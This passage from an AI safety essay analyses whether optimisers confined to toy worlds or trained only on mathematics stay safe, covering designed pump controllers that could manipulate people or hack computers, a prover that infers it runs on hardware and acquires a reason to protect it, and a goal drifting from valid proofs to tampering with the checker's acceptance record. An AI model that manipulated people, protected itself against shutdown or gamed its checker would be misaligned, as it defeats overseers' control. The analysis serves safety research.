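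The argument also weakens Kosoy's condition, which compares the lengths of descriptions. These lengths depend on the language used, so a toy world that takes 14,000 bits to describe in one language, where the alternative takes 15,000, could take more bits than the alternative in another. Only a large difference is likely to hold in every reasonable language. The relevant language is the one built into the AI, and nobody knows what that language is for a trained network.

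### Designs that contain agents

Information from the toy world can do harm even if the AI has no motive to send it, because people build the designs they see there. Suppose the most efficient pump has a controller that works out what kind of world it is in and acts accordingly. In the toy world, the controller runs the pump well and passes every test. When engineers build the pump in our world, its controller finds people it can manipulate and computers it can hack, and it may do so instead of pumping water.

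The AI that designed the pump needn't have intended any of this. An adaptable controller works in more conditions than a rigid one, so a search for efficient pumps could select it. Tests in the toy world show how the controller responds to observations that occur there, but the real copy will also receive observations that don't.

One of the three remedies Mennen considered is to build an AI that doesn't put agents in its designs, which requires a definition of "agent". Even a valve that opens above a certain pressure acts to bring about a state. A ban that covers such valves would rule out most useful machines, and a narrower ban needs a definition that excludes them, which nobody has provided.

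Another remedy is for people to inspect the designs and reject any that contain agents. The inspectors would face the same difficulty as researchers who look for a prover's goal in its parameters, and they would also be examining a kind of machine they had never seen.

Mennen's third remedy applies the restriction on the AI's successors, that they optimise only over toy worlds, to every agent in a design and every agent it builds. The controller of a real pump would then treat its sensor readings as readings from the toy world. It would pump water as long as the two worlds were similar enough, and would have no interest in people. But the restriction has to survive every generation of designs. If each generation had a 1% chance of losing it unnoticed, the chance of losing it at some point in 50 generations would be

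$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.39.$$

One critic objected that if people can simply design an AI "in such a way" that it builds only restricted agents, they might as well design it to be friendly from the start. The critic wanted a method for designing such an AI, or a proof that one exists. Mennen agreed that this would be valuable and conceded that the third remedy might be about as hard as making a general AI safe, but didn't expect it to be. The third remedy is still only a specification, because nobody has supplied a method for meeting it.

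Formal proofs largely avoid this problem because people can check a derivation without building anything it describes, as they did with the inert export of the Riemann proof.

### A prover that learns it is a computer

Kosoy considers systems mostly safe if they have no rich data about the physical world, since a system can't plan an attack on a world it has no information about. A prover trained only on mathematics might be such a system, but it is difficult to keep information about the world out of its training data. Random sentences of set theory contain nothing about people, but learning to prove them may not help with theorems that anyone cares about. If engineers instead train the prover on theorems that interest mathematicians, the choice of theorems gives it information about mathematicians. Textbooks would give it more information about the world, because they illustrate probability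 with dice and geometry with ladders.

Following a comment by Yudkowsky, Kosoy added that a system with access to enough of its past outputs might infer its own program, and from the program learn something about the universe in which people wrote it. She doubted that the program would contain enough information for an attack, but didn't rule it out.

One reasonable argument is that training would prevent the prover from taking any of this into account. In a closed subject such as chess, modeling the outside world uses up capacity and makes the network play worse, so training removes it long before it could become sophisticated enough to help. The evolved radio shows the limits of this argument. Its experimenters rewarded any output, even noise, so amplifying stray signals raised its score from the start. A prover on digital hardware has few such opportunities, and the argument seems sound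 if the prover trains only on formulas and cannot affect its own scores.

If the prover does discover that it is a computer, its goals might change. People who discovered that they lived in a simulation might well develop goals about the world outside it, such as keeping the simulation running. Some people conclude that a system trained only on mathematics could likewise acquire goals about our world.

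This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the people in the simulation care about their families and homes, which exist only while the computer runs, whereas a theorem stays true if the power fails. The discovery would therefore give a prover with a mixed goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible, a reason to protect its hardware. It would not give a prover with the function-scoring goal such a reason, provided that the goal keeps its meaning after the discovery.

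### Whether the goal keeps its meaning

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, examines what happens to a goal when an agent replaces its model of the world. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and it may not know what its goal requires.

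De Blanc's proposal is to translate the new model into the old one. If *U* gives the value of each state in the old model, and φ assigns states of the old model to states of the new one, then the new goal is

$$U_{\text{new}}=U\circ\varphi.$$

In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then learns that there are five. A program searched for the translation between the old and new models that best preserved the effects of moving and what the agent would see. It matched each new end to the corresponding old end and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

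Mathematical goals might seem safe from such crises, though de Blanc doesn't discuss them. The discovery of quantum physics, which changed what people believed about atoms, didn't change which numbers are prime. Similarly, a prover that learns about its hardware learns nothing new about what a valid derivation is, so it can keep that concept.

Keeping the concept doesn't guarantee that the goal stays attached to it. Suppose that a state of the prover's new model has two parts: *d*, which is 1 if its output is a valid derivation, and *w*, the state of the physical world. Let *r*(*w*) be 1 if Lean's record shows an acceptance. The old model had only one variable for success, and the prover could translate it in two ways:

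$$\varphi_1(d,w)=d,\qquad \varphi_2(d,w)=r(w).$$

The first translation produces the derivation goal and the second produces the printout goal. If the new model includes tampering, De Blanc's method would tend to favour the second translation, because it is designed to preserve what the agent sees, and the prover sees the record. A method that gave more weight to the prover's own checking of each step might favour the first.

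Physical concepts may also be sturdier than the example of the atoms suggests. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concept will translate into another agent's model, if both models make the same predictions. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two things that both agents observe, and Λ a hidden variable in the first agent's model. They prove that the translation is guaranteed exactly when

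$$X_1\perp X_2\mid\Lambda\quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0.$$

The first condition means that once Λ is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other. The second means that each observation is enough to determine Λ. The theorem also assumes that the other agent's hidden variables satisfy the first condition, and it has a version for cases that meet the conditions only approximately. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any large part of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one part give no further information about the details of another. So the concept of temperature, which de Blanc's agent seemed in danger of losing, should survive.

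The theorem is less helpful for mathematics. The truth of a particular mathematical statement never varies, so it is trivially a function of any variable in any model. The validity of a file does vary from one file to the next. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the verdicts of two perfect checkers, both validity and the checkers' shared verdict meet the two conditions. If the checkers have the same bug, their shared verdict still meets both conditions exactly, but validity doesn't, because acceptance no longer settles whether the file is valid. The theorem then guarantees that the printed verdict carries over to the prover's new model, but not that validity does.
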